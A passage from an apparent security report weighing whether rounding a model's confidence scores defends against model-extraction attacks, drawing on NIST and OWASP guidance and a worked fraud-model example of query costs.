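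In its 2025 report on attacks, NIST lists defenses against model extraction, but rounding is not among them. The defenses are query limits, detection of suspicious queries, and designs that leak less through side channels such as a chip's electromagnetic emissions. NIST warns that determined, well-funded attackers can get around these measures, and notes that differential privacy protects the training data but gives no guarantee against extraction.

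More detailed American guidance is still unfinished. In a January 2026 outline of security controls for predictive AI, NIST (2026) proposed output filtering and measures to stop people from extracting models and training data through normal use, but didn't mention rounding scores. NIST had planned to publish a full draft by mid-2026, but in October its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still listed only the outline.

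### Two defensible views

One view is that operators should round by default. Rounding takes little effort, and bands with boundaries at customers' thresholds need not change any decisions. For the fraud model, these bands raise the cost of recovering the parameters about twentyfold and lead attackers to send groups of similar queries, which the operator can look for. On this view, it doesn't matter much that a determined attacker can still succeed, because few security measures stop everyone and this one has little downside.

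The opposing view is that rounding misleads operators, because its best results come from tests against attackers who did not adapt to it. For example, the weight-recovery attack on small ReLU networks failed at 32 bits until researchers adapted it. OWASP compares hiding confidence to gradient masking, a defence that hides the slope an attacker would follow but leaves the model just as easy to fool. An operator who trusts rounding may allow more queries or delay adopting training methods that would protect people's records better.

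The disagreement is mostly about what operators do after they round. Suppose the fraud company gives each shop 1,000 queries a month. With exact probabilities, one account could recover the model in 101 queries, while with bands the edge search would take one account just over two months. Someone who favours rounding would count that delay as a real gain, but a sceptic would point out that an attacker with three accounts could finish in a day.
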